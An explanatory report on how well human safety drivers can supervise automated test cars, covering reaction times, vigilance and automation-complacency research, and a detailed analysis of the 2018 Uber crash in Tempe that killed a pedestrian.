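For an alert safety driver, 1.5 seconds from a visible fault to the first input seems a fair working figure. It is longer than the overall averages of 0.83 and 1.14 seconds in the company reports, close to the slowest reaction in BMW's experiment, and a little shorter than the 1.8 seconds from Zhang and colleagues' formula. It would be far too short for a driver who was looking away, as the driver in Tempe was, unlike those in these experiments.

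### Two worked examples

The first example is a car that fails to brake. If the car travels at speed v, the driver's reaction takes t seconds and the car then brakes at a steady a, the stopping distance is

$$d = vt+\frac{v^2}{2a}$$

Assuming a safety driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes hard, at 0.7 g (6.9 m/s²), a car travelling at 10 km/h stops in about 4.7 metres, 4.2 of them covered during the reaction. At 45 mph it needs about 60 metres, about half of that before braking begins.

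These are the stopping distances with other reaction times, at the same braking and without the car's own lag:

| Speed | 0.83 s (average in company reports) | 1.5 s (assumed) | 2.72 s (mean of 129 studies) | 4.8 s (slowest 1 in 100, from the assumed distribution) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 km/h | 2.9 m | 4.7 m | 8.1 m | 13.9 m |
| 30 km/h | 12 m | 18 m | 28 m | 45 m |
| 45 mph (72 km/h) | 46 m | 60 m | 84 m | 126 m |
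| 65 mph (105 km/h) | 86 m | 105 m | 141 m | 201 m |

At 10 km/h, even the very slow takeover stops the car within 14 metres, which is much of the reason the speed limit in Wayve's first trial mattered so much. At 45 mph, the difference in stopping distance between an average simulator participant and an average test driver in the company reports is 38 metres, or about eight car lengths.

The second example is a car that steers when it should go straight. A car 1.8 metres wide in the middle of a lane 3.6 metres wide has 0.9 metres to spare on each side. Suppose a fault pushes it sideways with a lateral acceleration of 3 m/s². The distance it moves sideways is half the acceleration times the time squared, so it reaches the line after

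$$t=\sqrt{\frac{2\times0.9}{3}}\approx0.8\ \text{seconds}$$

The quickest participant in BMW's experiment would have started to steer back before the line. A driver with the slowest reaction, 1.44 seconds, would by then have moved about 3 metres sideways, nearly a full lane. (BMW's drifts must have been much gentler than this, since the cars there put only one wheel over the line.)

A driver who starts to steer back at 0.8 seconds would still be too late to stay in the lane, because the car is already moving sideways at 2.3 m/s and that movement takes time to stop. If the driver steers back as hard as the fault steered away, the car moves as far sideways during the correction as it did before it, for a total of 3t² metres, where t is the time in seconds before the driver starts to steer back. To keep this under 0.9 metres, the driver has to start within 0.55 seconds.

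A small steering error is enough to cause this at speed. For a car with an assumed 2.8 metres between its axles, turning the front wheels by about 1.2 degrees at 45 mph produces a sideways acceleration of 3 m/s². At 10 km/h, the same angle would take 5.6 seconds to carry the car to the line, which gives an alert driver plenty of time.

### Which faults can a person catch?

A safety driver can catch a fault if it becomes visible early enough for the driver to react and the car to respond. Drivers can usually catch slow drifts in time, and almost any fault at walking or jogging pace if they keep a few metres of clearance. They can also catch a car heading for the wrong lane at a quiet junction, or one speeding up with 200 metres of clear road ahead.

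A failure to brake is harder for the driver to correct than the stopping distances suggest, because the driver first has to decide that the car is not going to brake by itself. Suppose a policy normally slows for a stationary van at 3 m/s². From 45 mph it would start braking 67 metres away. If it doesn't, a driver braking at 0.7 g has to start no later than 29 metres away. The car covers the 38 metres in between in 1.9 seconds. With the spread of reaction times assumed earlier, about a third of takeovers would come too late to stop the car before the van, even with the driver watching the whole time.

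At 10 km/h the same calculation leaves only about 0.3 seconds, so a driver who waits for proof of a fault will often be too late at any speed. The practical solution is to take over before the car has done anything wrong, though some of these takeovers will be unnecessary. Taking over 5 metres from the van is early enough at 10 km/h, but at 45 mph the driver would have to intervene more than 60 metres away, when a working policy would barely have begun to slow the car.

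A safety driver usually cannot correct sudden steering at speed in time. In the example above, only the fastest reactions in BMW's experiment would have kept the car in its lane, and the drivers in that experiment were alert. If a pedestrian steps out from behind a van 20 metres ahead of a car travelling at 45 mph, a safety driver also cannot stop in time, but neither could any other driver.

A test team can give the safety driver time to catch steering faults by capping how hard the policy may steer. If the driver needs 1.5 seconds to take over, the cap must be about 0.4 m/s² of lateral acceleration to keep the car within its 0.9-metre margin. At 30 km/h, a car with that cap could not follow any bend with a radius under about 170 metres, so it could not turn at an ordinary street corner.

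## Why does a supervisor's attention decline?

Most measured takeover times come from alert people, but a safety driver may watch a car drive correctly for three hours and then have a second or two to notice that it is about to hit something.

### Three ways to miss a fault

If the car fails to see a parked van in the third hour of a shift and the safety driver reacts late, one possible cause is a vigilance decrement, in which people detect fewer rare signals the longer they monitor for them. It comes from the length of the watch, and it also affects people who watch a radar screen with no automation.

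Another possible cause is automation complacency, which is insufficient monitoring of an automated system, typically because it seldom fails. A complacent driver may not be tired, but has seen the car pass two hundred parked vans and has stopped checking whether it has detected the next one.

A safety driver may also just be distracted, for example by a video on a phone, which is what investigators concluded about the driver in Tempe. This can happen in the first minute of a shift, and in cars with no automation.

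These causes can reinforce each other, since a bored driver who no longer expects faults is more likely to pick up a phone. They also look the same in a crash record, but they need different remedies. A rest break won't help a driver who trusts the car too much, and taking away the phone won't stop a driver's mind from wandering.

### Time on watch

During the Second World War, British airborne radar observers searched the Bay of Biscay for German submarines. They were well trained and had good reason to concentrate, but they missed more signals as a flight went on. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter in a US National Academies book on tank crews.

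Mackworth replaced the radar with a simpler task, described in Shalev's *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*. A 6-inch pointer moved around a plain white surface in equal steps, one per second. It skipped a step twelve times in 20 minutes, and participants had to report each skip. Some people watched for one hour, some for two hours, and some for two half-hours with a half-hour break.

In Mackworth's clock-watching experiments, detection fell by about 10% in the first half-hour, then declined more slowly for the rest of the two hours. A break restored it completely. Participants who were waiting for a telephone message did worse overall, but they improved sharply when they received a message after an hour to try harder. Mackworth also warned some participants that a supposed aircraft would enter a danger zone and that they should expect more signals then. The warning had no effect, so telling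 safety drivers that their job is dangerous may not help much either.

Later experiments mostly matched Mackworth's. The decline is usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it happens in the first 15. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of this research, reproduces curves from three laboratories. In one, detection fell from about 85% to 75%, and in the other two it fell from roughly 70% to just above 50%.

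A safety driver's job is harder than the clock test in one respect, because the signals are rarer and people detect rare signals less accurately. Mackworth's participants had a signal every 100 seconds on average, while a serious driving fault may come once in many hours.

In other respects a street may be easier to watch than a clock. In some experiments, people monitored between 6 and 36 sources of signals for several hours with little or no decline, although they missed many signals throughout. Fisk and Schneider (1981) also found no decline once people had practised a detection task for several hundred trials and could do it almost automatically. Most drivers have years of practice at noticing brake lights but much less at noticing that a particular policy has misread a scene, and every software update may change what they have to look for.

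### Does the driver see less, or act less readily?

A person who misses more faults may have become worse at telling a fault from normal driving, or may now want stronger evidence before reacting. Signal detection theory separates these. It treats the evidence at any moment as a number that tends to be higher when there really is a fault. The sensitivity d′ is how far apart the two averages are, in standard deviations, and the criterion c is how strong the evidence must be before the person acts. If the evidence follows a normal distribution in both cases, the rates are

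$$\text{faults caught}=\Phi\!\left(\tfrac{d'}{2}-c\right),\qquad \text{false alarms}=\Phi\!\left(-\tfrac{d'}{2}-c\right)$$

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. For a safety driver, a false alarm is a needless takeover. These are some assumed cases:

| State of the driver | Faults caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the shift (d′ = 2, c = 0) | 84% | 16% |
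| Lower sensitivity (d′ = 1, c = 0) | 69% | 31% |
| Stricter criterion (d′ = 2, c = 0.5) | 69% | 7% |
| As at the start, but not attending 18% of the time | 69% | 13% |

The driver catches 69% of faults in each of the last three rows, so a researcher has to count false alarms to tell the rows apart.

Since 1963, psychologists have disagreed about which of these happens. That year, Broadbent and Gregory found that their observers' criterion became stricter during a watch, while Jane Mackworth and Taylor found that sensitivity fell. Jerison and Pickett suggested that observers sometimes stop attending to the display. Such lapses are hard to identify from the data, because they reduce both correct detections and false alarms. Anyone who applied the formulas to the last row would wrongly conclude that d′ had dropped to about 1.6 and c had risen to about 0.3.

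*Vigilance and Target Detection* attributes the decline mostly to a stricter criterion, and to true losses of sensitivity only in very demanding tasks. The 2025 review also reports recent doubts about sensitivity loss, partly because false alarms are rare in many of the experiments.

A stricter criterion can be a reasonable response to experience. Suppose p is the probability that a doubtful moment is a real fault. To keep the average cost as low as possible, a driver should take over when the evidence is at least β times as likely under a fault as under normal driving, where

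$$\beta=\frac{1-p}{p}\times\frac{\text{cost of a needless takeover}}{\text{cost of a missed fault}}$$

If a missed fault is 10,000 times as bad as a needless takeover, and one doubtful moment in 1,000 is a real fault, β is about 0.1, so the driver should take over even when the evidence favours normal driving by nearly ten to one. If only one doubtful moment in 10,000 is a real fault, β is about 1, so the driver should take over only when the evidence favours a fault.

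When software rarely fails, a driver has a sound reason to wait for stronger evidence of a fault before taking over. But while drivers learn how rare faults are from every uneventful hour, hardly any of them ever experience the consequences of missing one. A driver who judges a missed fault to be 100 times as bad as a needless takeover will wait for evidence 100 times as strong as a driver who judges it to be 10,000 times as bad.

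### Automation that seldom fails

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the basic problem in "Ironies of Automation" (1983), which was about industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate a job because they think a machine will do it better than a person, then ask a person to check that the machine is doing it properly. Bainbridge cited the vigilance experiments as evidence that people cannot do this for long. She also pointed out that operators lose manual skill when they seldom use it, although a failure may require more skill than usual.

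*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) reports an experiment using a simplified flight simulation. Twenty-four adults steered a target and managed fuel by hand while a computer monitored four gauges. The gauges malfunctioned 16 times in each 10-minute block. The computer normally corrected the malfunctions, and the participant had to catch the ones it missed.

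For half of the participants, the computer caught the same number of malfunctions in every block, either 14 of 16 (87.5%) or 9 of 16 (56.25%). For the others, it switched between these two rates every 10 minutes. Everyone did four sessions of three blocks, and in the last two blocks the computer caught none of the malfunctions.

The two groups began with about the same detection rate. From the second block onwards, the group whose automation varied in reliability caught significantly more of the malfunctions that the automation missed, and after the fourth block it caught more than 80%. The constant-reliability group's detection rate stayed low. It improved when the automation failed completely, but still did not reach the other group's level.

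Parasuraman and colleagues found that people monitored automation less well when its reliability was constant. They found no significant difference between people whose computer always caught 87.5% of malfunctions and those whose computer always caught 56.25%, but with 24 people split into four groups, the experiment could easily have missed one. A later meta-analysis of 18 studies by Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues did find that more automation helped people with routine work but made them worse at recovering when the automation failed.

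The experimenters told participants to focus on steering and fuel because the gauges would be automated, but also to supervise the automation and catch what it missed. Participants may have missed some of the malfunctions because they were following the instruction to focus on steering and fuel.

In a 1993 study by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, people detected automation failures very efficiently when monitoring was their only task, whether the automation's reliability was constant or variable. In a 2010 review, Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that complacency arises when manual tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention. They found it in experts as well as beginners, and concluded that simple practice does not remove it.

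On this evidence, a safety driver who only watches should monitor better than one who also has to log data or answer messages, but how much better is unclear. In the 1992 experiment, even the more reliable automation left the person two malfunctions to catch every 10 minutes, far more than a mature driving system would, and no session lasted longer than half an hour.

### Looking at the obstacle and hitting it

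The most worrying driving evidence comes from *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018), which studied 106 Volvo employees as they supervised a highly reliable automated car on a test track in Sweden. In the two most relevant experiments, 76 of them followed another car for 30 minutes at up to 70 km/h. The lead car then swerved to reveal a stationary balloon car or a bag of rubbish in the lane, about 60 metres, or 3 seconds, ahead. The automated car neither braked nor gave a warning.

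Twenty-one of the 76 drivers (28%) crashed while looking at the object. They had been told about the system's limits, and most had attended a class on them about a week before. Reminders had kept their eyes on the road. They could also have avoided the crash. A driver who reacted in 1.5 seconds and then braked hard, at 0.7 g, would have stopped after about 57 metres, and the road was otherwise empty, so drivers could have steered round the object too.

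Before that, 16 of these drivers had experienced a different fault, in which the car drifted into the next lane. Some of them did not steer back, and the car stayed out of its lane for 8 to 18 seconds before returning by itself. BMW's participants did better, but they were all paying attention when the car began to drift.

Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021), in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, reviewed videos of the same 76 drivers. Thirty had been required to keep their hands on the wheel, with a reminder after 5 seconds off it and a sound after 10, but they responded no earlier than the others. Drivers who crashed were generally later at every stage, from the first sign of surprise to steering and braking, and some hit the object without ever touching the wheel.

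Of the drivers who crashed, 95% said afterwards that they had expected the car to act. Only drivers who reported high trust crashed. But the researchers asked about trust after the event, when drivers who had hit the balloon car had a reason to say they had expected their own car to stop. The finding would be stronger if the researchers had asked beforehand.

(The paper also says that 74% of the drivers who avoided the object "did expect or were uncertain about" an intervention by the car. If this is not a misprint, expecting the car to act was common among both groups, and the drivers who avoided the object differed mainly in acting anyway.)

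Where drivers look still matters. An analysis of glances during the preceding half-hour found that 70% of the drivers who crashed had paid little visual attention to the road ahead. But the experiment shows that a driver can be looking at the right place at the critical moment and still not act, so a camera that checks only where the eyes point will miss some unprepared drivers.

### Drivers in ordinary cars

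*Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* reports that drivers in a simulator made their first relevant manoeuvre later, and had a lower time-to-collision, when they supervised a hands-off Level 2 system than when they drove themselves. In manual driving, most acted before a hazard had fully developed.

Researchers have studied where Tesla drivers on real roads look just before and after they switch off Autopilot, the company's Level 2 system. InsideEVs reported that the study drew on about 500,000 miles of Autopilot driving and modelled glances before and after 290 disengagements by drivers. Drivers looked away from the road more when Autopilot was on. We can't infer from this how many would have missed a hazard, since everyone in the sample had just taken control.

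The main evidence against a decline in attention comes from Lex Fridman and colleagues at MIT. Their *Human Side of Tesla Autopilot* (2019) concluded that the drivers in its sample maintained "functional vigilance". The Drive's *MIT Study Showing High “Functional Vigilance” Among Autopilot Users* explains that this covers the ability to detect critical signals and to judge when and where to hand over to the automation. This is sensible to measure, because a driver who glances at the radio on an empty motorway and takes over before every difficult junction may be supervising well.

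The cars had cameras inside and recorded 323,384 miles, 34.8% of them on Autopilot. The team examined 18,928 disengagements and judged that about 8,700 involved a "tricky situation" that could in theory have led to a crash. Slashdot's *MIT Study* reports that drivers acted before the problem developed in 90.6% of these situations and responded in good time in another 4.5%. The team classed the remaining 4.9% as "other". No driver responded late or missed the problem.

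This is far more driving than any track experiment provides, but the researchers could hardly have found a missed problem, because they looked for tricky situations among disengagements, and a driver who fails to notice a hazard usually doesn't disengage. If the car then handles the hazard, or a pedestrian stops at the kerb, the lapse is left out of the sample. The drivers also had cameras pointed at them while they used Autopilot, and they may well have been more careful than most.

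Even if the count is right, zero misses in 8,700 tricky situations does not rule out a miss rate high enough to matter. If drivers missed one in 2,900, a sample of this size would still contain no misses about 5% of the time. These drivers met a tricky situation roughly every 13 miles on Autopilot, so the data are compatible with one miss about every 37,500 miles, which is less than the 50,000 miles of supervised testing that California requires.

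Fridman's drivers may have stayed attentive because they met a tricky situation every 13 miles. That is several per hour at motorway speed, enough to remind a driver that the system makes mistakes. Volvo's participants, by contrast, first saw half an hour of almost perfect driving. Both findings fit the laboratory evidence that people watch more carefully when they keep encountering problems. If this explanation is right, we can learn little from Fridman's study about how well people supervise a system that fails once in 5,000 miles.

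### What about professional safety drivers?

No published experiment appears to measure how professional safety drivers' attention changes over a shift. Volvo's researchers deliberately excluded employees who worked as test drivers. Companies' recordings from inside their own test cars would be the obvious data to use, but companies have little reason to publish examples of their drivers being inattentive.

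Safety drivers know from their training that the software is unfinished, and their employer can dismiss them for using a phone. But the wartime radar observers were also trained and motivated professionals, and they still missed more signals as a flight went on. It seems safest to assume that safety drivers do better than Volvo's participants at the start of a shift, but for an unknown length of time.

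### Is "complacency" a fault in the person?

Marc Green, a human-factors specialist who has worked as an expert witness, objects to the term "complacency" in *Death By Uber 4* because, in everyday English, a complacent person is smug and ought to know better. He was writing about the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigated the Tempe crash and defined automation complacency as a kind of "self-satisfaction" that rests on an "unjustified assumption" that the system is working properly. A 1976 coding manual for NASA's aviation incident reports uses almost the same wording.

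Green argues that this definition explains one invisible mental state by two others. It is also circular, because investigators infer from the crash that the driver was complacent and then use the complacency to explain the crash. He asks how many uneventful trips a driver would need before the assumption became "justified". In his view, the observable facts are that the driver monitored a reliable system for a long time and then reacted late, and adding a state of mind to them only blames the driver for something the company's test design made predictable.

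*Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, a paper on how people assign responsibility, describes how supervisors can lose track of a situation without meaning to, because monotonous driving makes the mind wander.

The charge of circularity is fair when an investigator has only the crash as evidence, but it does not apply to Parasuraman's experiments. They measured how many malfunctions people caught under different conditions, which did not require a crash or a guess about whether people were self-satisfied. "Insufficient" monitoring can be defined in the same way, as catching fewer faults than the same person catches when monitoring is the only task.

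Green also overstates his case when he calls the effect inevitable. In Volvo's experiments, all the drivers had the same half-hour of reliable driving, and 28% of them crashed. A company can therefore predict that some of its supervisors will fail, but not which ones. Some of the difference between them may come from their choices, since picking up a phone is a choice in a way that daydreaming is not.

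So a driver may have broken a rule, and the employer may also have created conditions in which somebody was likely to break it. The NTSB reached a similar conclusion about the Tempe crash. It named the driver's inattention as the probable cause and listed the company's failure to deal with automation complacency among the contributing factors. Green still objects to the ranking, because most readers remember only the probable cause. His objection seems right if the aim is to prevent the next crash, since a company can redesign the job for all its safety drivers at once. It is weaker for judging whether one particular driver behaved badly. Green does use "complacency" as shorthand for the lower vigilance and slower responses of people who monitor reliable automation, which is close to what Parasuraman's group measured.

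## What went wrong in Tempe in March 2018?

At 9:58 pm on Sunday 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's self-driving division hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was alone in the car. The fullest account is the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), which draws on the car's logs and video from a camera facing the driver.

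The car was a Volvo XC90, to which Uber had added its own ADS with radars, cameras and a lidar (a laser scanner that measures distances). The ADS had been driving for about 19 minutes and was on the second lap of an 11.2-mile test route. The car was in the right-hand lane at about 45 mph (72 km/h), the speed limit. The road was dry and had street lighting. Herzberg was crossing from the median on the car's left, where there was no crosswalk.

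### The last six seconds

| Seconds before impact | Speed | What the software took Herzberg for, and where it expected her to go | Other events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 44 mph | Not yet detected | Vasquez looks down |
| 5.6 | 44 mph | Vehicle; no prediction | Radar detects her, about 107 m ahead |
| 5.2 | 45 mph | Unknown object; stationary | |
| 4.2 | 45 mph | Vehicle; stationary | |
| 3.9 | 45 mph | Vehicle; driving along the next lane | The car leaves a bend, 74 m from the impact point |
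| 3.8 to 2.7 | 45 mph | Switches several times between vehicle and unknown object | |
| 2.6 | 45 mph | Bicycle; stationary | |
| 2.5 | 45 mph | Bicycle; riding along the next lane | |
| 1.5 | 44 mph | Unknown object; stationary, partly in the car's lane | The software plans to steer round her |
| 1.2 | 43 mph | Bicycle; in the car's lane | The software recognises an emergency and suppresses braking |
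| 1 | 43 mph | No change | Vasquez looks up |
| 0.2 | 41 mph | No change | Suppression ends, an alert sounds and the software plans a gentle slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39 mph | | Vasquez steers left, which switches the ADS off |
| 0 | 39 mph | | Impact |
| 0.7 after | 37 mph | | Vasquez brakes |

The car lost a few miles per hour before the impact only because it was due to turn right at the next junction.

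The sensors detected Herzberg in good time, but the software kept losing track of her movement. Each time it changed her classification, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as stationary. When it classified her as a vehicle or bicycle for long enough to detect movement, it assumed she would continue along the left lane, as traffic normally does. In both cases, it predicted that she would stay out of the car's path.

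The positions and lane widths in the NTSB report imply that Herzberg was walking at about 1.7 metres per second. A straight-line projection from two readings a second apart would have put her in the car's lane at about the time the car arrived. Instead, 1.5 seconds before impact, the software treated her as a stationary object and planned to pass her on the right, the direction she was walking.

The software's predictions also did not allow for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, although Uber knew this happened and had prepared its safety drivers for it. The drivers told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers while the ADS was driving, and on the training course they had to avoid motorised dummies that stepped into the road.

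### Why the car did not brake

Uber's software treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision would take braking harder than 7 m/s² (0.71 g), or braking that built up faster than 5 m/s³. It then held off braking for one second, which Uber called action suppression. During that second the software checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path, and the safety driver had a chance to take over. But the car gave no alert when the second began, so a safety driver who had not already seen the hazard had no reason to act.

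(IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*, written before the final report, has the software alerting the driver during suppression. The final report is explicit that it did not.)

After the one second had passed, the software braked hard only if it could still prevent the collision within the two limits. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and began to slow the car gently. Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make a crash less severe. In Tempe the alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, and even the fastest participant in BMW's steering experiment needed 0.42 seconds to react.

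Uber briefly suppressed braking because of false alarms. A system in development detects hazards that aren't there, and a car that brakes hard for nothing may well be hit from behind. In the 18 months before the crash, Uber's test cars had been in 37 crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of them another vehicle ran into the back of the Uber car. The NTSB does not say how many of these followed needless braking. It accepted that a brief suppression could be technically reasonable, but not in a system that also would not brake when a crash was already unavoidable.

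Action suppression is the best-known detail of the crash, but the limits on braking probably mattered more. When the software recognised the emergency, the car was about 22 metres from Herzberg. These are rough estimates of the impact speed if the car had started braking at that moment, assuming that the brakes take 0.3 seconds to respond:

| Braking from 1.2 seconds before impact | Speed at impact |
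|---|---|
| None, beyond the planned slowdown (what happened) | 39 mph |
| Within both of Uber's limits | about 34 mph |
| At 0.71 g, with no limit on how fast the braking builds up | about 25 mph |
| At 0.92 g, which police found the car could manage on that road | about 17 mph |

Under Uber's limits, braking took 1.4 seconds to reach full strength, longer than the time left before impact. Stopping from 44 mph within those limits takes about 41 metres, so the software would have had to recognise the danger a little over 2 seconds before impact. If Uber had removed only the one-second pause, the software would have gone straight to the gentle slowdown, and the alert would have sounded 1.2 seconds before impact instead of 0.2.

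### The emergency brake that was switched off

The Volvo came from the factory with a warning for the driver and automatic emergency braking (AEB), which brakes the car when it predicts a collision. Both worked when a person was driving but switched off when Uber's ADS took over.

Uber and Volvo gave two reasons. The Volvo radar and Uber's radars used the same frequencies and could have misread each other's signals, and the car's brake module had no way to prioritize commands if both systems sent them.

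Volvo later simulated how its own system would have responded, using 20 variations in Herzberg's walking speed and angle. The warning would have sounded 2.5 seconds before impact, and the brakes would have come on 1.4 seconds before. The simulated car avoided her in 17 of the 20 because slowing down gave her time to walk clear. In the other three it hit her at less than 10 mph.

Volvo had an interest in this result and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. Slowing from about 43 mph to under 10 is also more than the 28 mph reduction the system was supposed to achieve for pedestrians. But when Thatcham Research, a British car-testing organisation, repeated the scenario on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle, the standard Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it. AEB would very probably have made the crash survivable, and might well have prevented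 it.

The radar conflict was not hard to solve. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, nine months after the crash, it had moved its own radars to another frequency and agreed with Volvo on which system should have priority. It had also removed action suppression, allowed braking to build up four times as fast, and made the software keep an object's earlier positions when its category changed. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the newer software started braking more than 4 seconds before the original impact. (By then the engineers knew exactly which case the software had to pass.)

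With automatic emergency braking off and the software's own braking limited, Vasquez was the only protection left against a sudden hazard. Uber also expected its safety drivers to intervene only when a collision was imminent, not when the software had misclassified something. At 45 mph, a driver who waited that long would have very little time to react.

### From two people to one

When Vasquez joined Uber in June 2017, each test car carried two people. The safety driver watched the road, while an "event tagger" in the passenger seat followed the car's path on a laptop and noted anything unusual. In September and October 2017 Uber gave both jobs to the safety driver. It wanted to put more test cars on the road, and it said that a new dashboard tablet had made tagging simple enough for one person to do both. Vasquez, who had started as a tagger, began training as a sole safety driver on 25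 October.

The NTSB criticised the change from two operators to one because it gave the remaining person more to do and left nobody else to watch the road. The extra work doesn't seem to have mattered on the night. Vasquez told investigators that she had been using the tablet just before the crash, but its log contains no input from her during the last 19 minutes. The missing colleague mattered more, because a second person might have seen Herzberg and would have made it much harder to stream a television programme at the wheel.

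According to the streaming service's records, a programme played on Vasquez's account from 9:16 to 9:59 pm, which covers the whole trip. The NTSB found from the cabin video that, for 34% of the time the car was moving, she was looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone before setting off. She looked down 23 times in the last three minutes. Her longest look down lasted 26.5 seconds and came on the same stretch of road during the previous lap.

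Her lawyers later gave a different account of what she was looking at instead of the road, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). They said she was looking at Uber's staff messaging program on a work phone on her right knee, while the show played on her own phone on the passenger seat. The phone in the console was out of the camera's view, so the video shows where she looked but not what she was looking at.

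The safety driver could respond when alerted. About 19 minutes before the crash, the automated driving system sounded an alert that it was switching off, and she took control 3 seconds later. But the system did not alert her to Herzberg until it was too late.

### What Uber knew about its drivers

Under Uber's written procedures, safety drivers had to keep their hands hovering over the wheel and a foot over the brake, and they were not allowed to use a phone. Uber put phone use in its most serious class of offence, for which the penalty was dismissal.

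Each car had a camera facing the driver, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings, and usually only after someone had reported a possible offence. Even so, they caught 18 safety drivers using phones between April 2017 and February 2018. Uber dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. Such infrequent checks probably missed many more. Uber had 254 safety drivers in Tempe alone, although the 18 may have come from several cities.

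Vasquez was not one of the 18. The NTSB found no sign that anyone at Uber had reviewed her recordings before the crash. She had driven the route 73 times with the ADS in control since finishing her training, and no colleague had reported her. She had also won an award for her work in the last quarter of 2017. Uber based the award on professionalism, collaboration and initiative, none of which required anyone to check whether she watched the road.

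Nobody at the division had safety as their only job. It employed more than 1,000 people but had no safety department and no formal safety plan, and the head of operations, who had no experience of safety management, doubled as safety manager. The company also had a drug-testing policy, but it did not test Vasquez before she started work, during her employment or after the crash. (A police specialist who examined her that night saw no reason to test her, and the NTSB ruled out drugs and tiredness as causes.)

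### Could an attentive driver have stopped?

The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and begin to respond, depending on when the driver could have been expected to see her. The radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but the car was still in a bend, where drivers tend to look only along their own lane. It reached the straight 3.9 seconds before impact, when she had just entered the lane next to the car's. According to the NTSB, full braking had to begin about 2 seconds before impact in both cases, which left 3.5 seconds from the first detection or 1.9 seconds from the start of the straight.

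That deadline is a little too strict. The NTSB calculated that the car would take 2.1 seconds to stop from 44 mph, and seems to have required it to stop before the moment when it would otherwise have hit her. But a car that brakes steadily to a stop covers only half the distance it would have covered at constant speed:

$$d=\frac{v^2}{2a}=\frac{19.7^2}{2\times 9.0}\approx 21\ \text{metres}$$

The car was still about 40 metres away 2.1 seconds before impact. If the brakes took 0.3 seconds to respond, a driver could have braked as late as about 1.5 seconds before impact and still avoided the collision. That left about 2.4 seconds to react after the car reached the straight.

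Suppose an attentive safety driver's reaction times follow the distribution assumed earlier, with an average of 1.8 seconds and a standard deviation of 0.9. These are the chances of reacting too late to stop:

| Time available to react | Chance of reacting too late to stop |
|---|---|
| 1.9 s (NTSB, from the straight) | 36% |
| 2.4 s (from the straight, by stopping distance) | 20% |
| 3.5 s (NTSB, from first detection) | 5% |

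A driver who braked too late to stop before reaching the pedestrian could still have greatly reduced the harm. Full braking from 1 second before impact would have cut the speed to about 26 mph. Braking earlier would also have delayed the car, giving the pedestrian more time to move out of its path. She was covering nearly a metre every half second.

This all depends on whether a driver could have seen her. She was wearing a dark coat, and her bicycle had no reflectors facing the car. In the car's own video she appears only about 2 seconds before impact, which would have left a driver about half a second to react. But investigators who visited the site at the same hour found that the street lighting was much better than the video suggests. Four days after the crash, a police officer driving the same car at 5 mph could see a colleague standing with a bicycle from 637 feet (194 metres) away.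 He was driving slowly and knew what to look for, so 194 metres overstates how far away a driver would notice someone on a normal drive, but it is more than two and a half times the 74 metres that matter here.

The crashes on Volvo's test track showed that even a driver who saw Herzberg might not have reacted. Those drivers had about 3 seconds to react, a little less than a driver leaving the bend in Tempe would have had. Police called the crash "entirely avoidable", according to Insurance Journal's *No Criminal Liability for Uber in Fatal 2018 Arizona Self-Driving Car Crash* (2019). "Probably avoidable" seems closer to the evidence, at least for a single safety driver with no help from the car.

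### Fixed software under test

Uber's car ran software version 2018.071.3pl, as did the other XC90s in the fleet, and was not learning or exploring as it drove. It hit Herzberg because of how its engineers had designed its prediction and braking. The crash is therefore evidence about human supervision but not about the safety of reinforcement learning on a road, so opponents of on-road learning are wrong to cite it as an example.

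Even as evidence about supervision, the Tempe crash is a single, extreme case. It can't give a failure rate, and it offers little evidence about a safety driver who follows the rules and slowly loses concentration. It does show that a company can count on a human constraint that isn't operating. In the formula for the human override, the switch I stays at 0 when nobody is watching, whatever the policy proposes. For about a third of the time the car was moving, Uber had no protection from its safety driver and no way of knowing this without looking at the video.

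Uber's fleet had driven this route about 50,000 times, but this long record of safe trips did not reveal driver inattention either. As long as the software copes, a trip ends the same way whether or not the driver is paying attention.

### Probable cause, and the objection to it

The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the ADS because her phone distracted her. It found that Uber contributed through inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of safety drivers, and a lack of adequate measures against automation complacency, and it traced all three failures to the company's poor safety culture. It also cited Herzberg's decision to cross where she did while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

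(A brick pattern on the median looked like a footpath leading to the place where she crossed, although signs told pedestrians to use the crosswalk. After the crash, the city replaced the bricks with rocks.)

Uber's conduct supports Marc Green's objection that this ranking blames the driver for a predictable lapse. The company had already caught 18 people doing what Vasquez did, and it had taken away the colleague who might have stopped her. NTSB vice chairman Bruce Landsberg wrote that the crash was "predictable and avoidable". NHPR reported that Vasquez's defence lawyer, Albert Jaynes Morrison, told the court that with one person in the car it was "not a question of if but when".

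The timing makes it harder to argue that the automation lulled Vasquez into inattention. The show started at 9:16 pm, about three minutes before the car reached a public road, so her attention did not simply fade during that evening's drive. The 73 earlier runs may have taught her that she could watch without consequence. The NTSB calls her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, which is plausible, but its analysis of her glances covers only the crash trip. Recordings from her first weeks alone in the car would be better evidence, because they could show whether she started out attentive.

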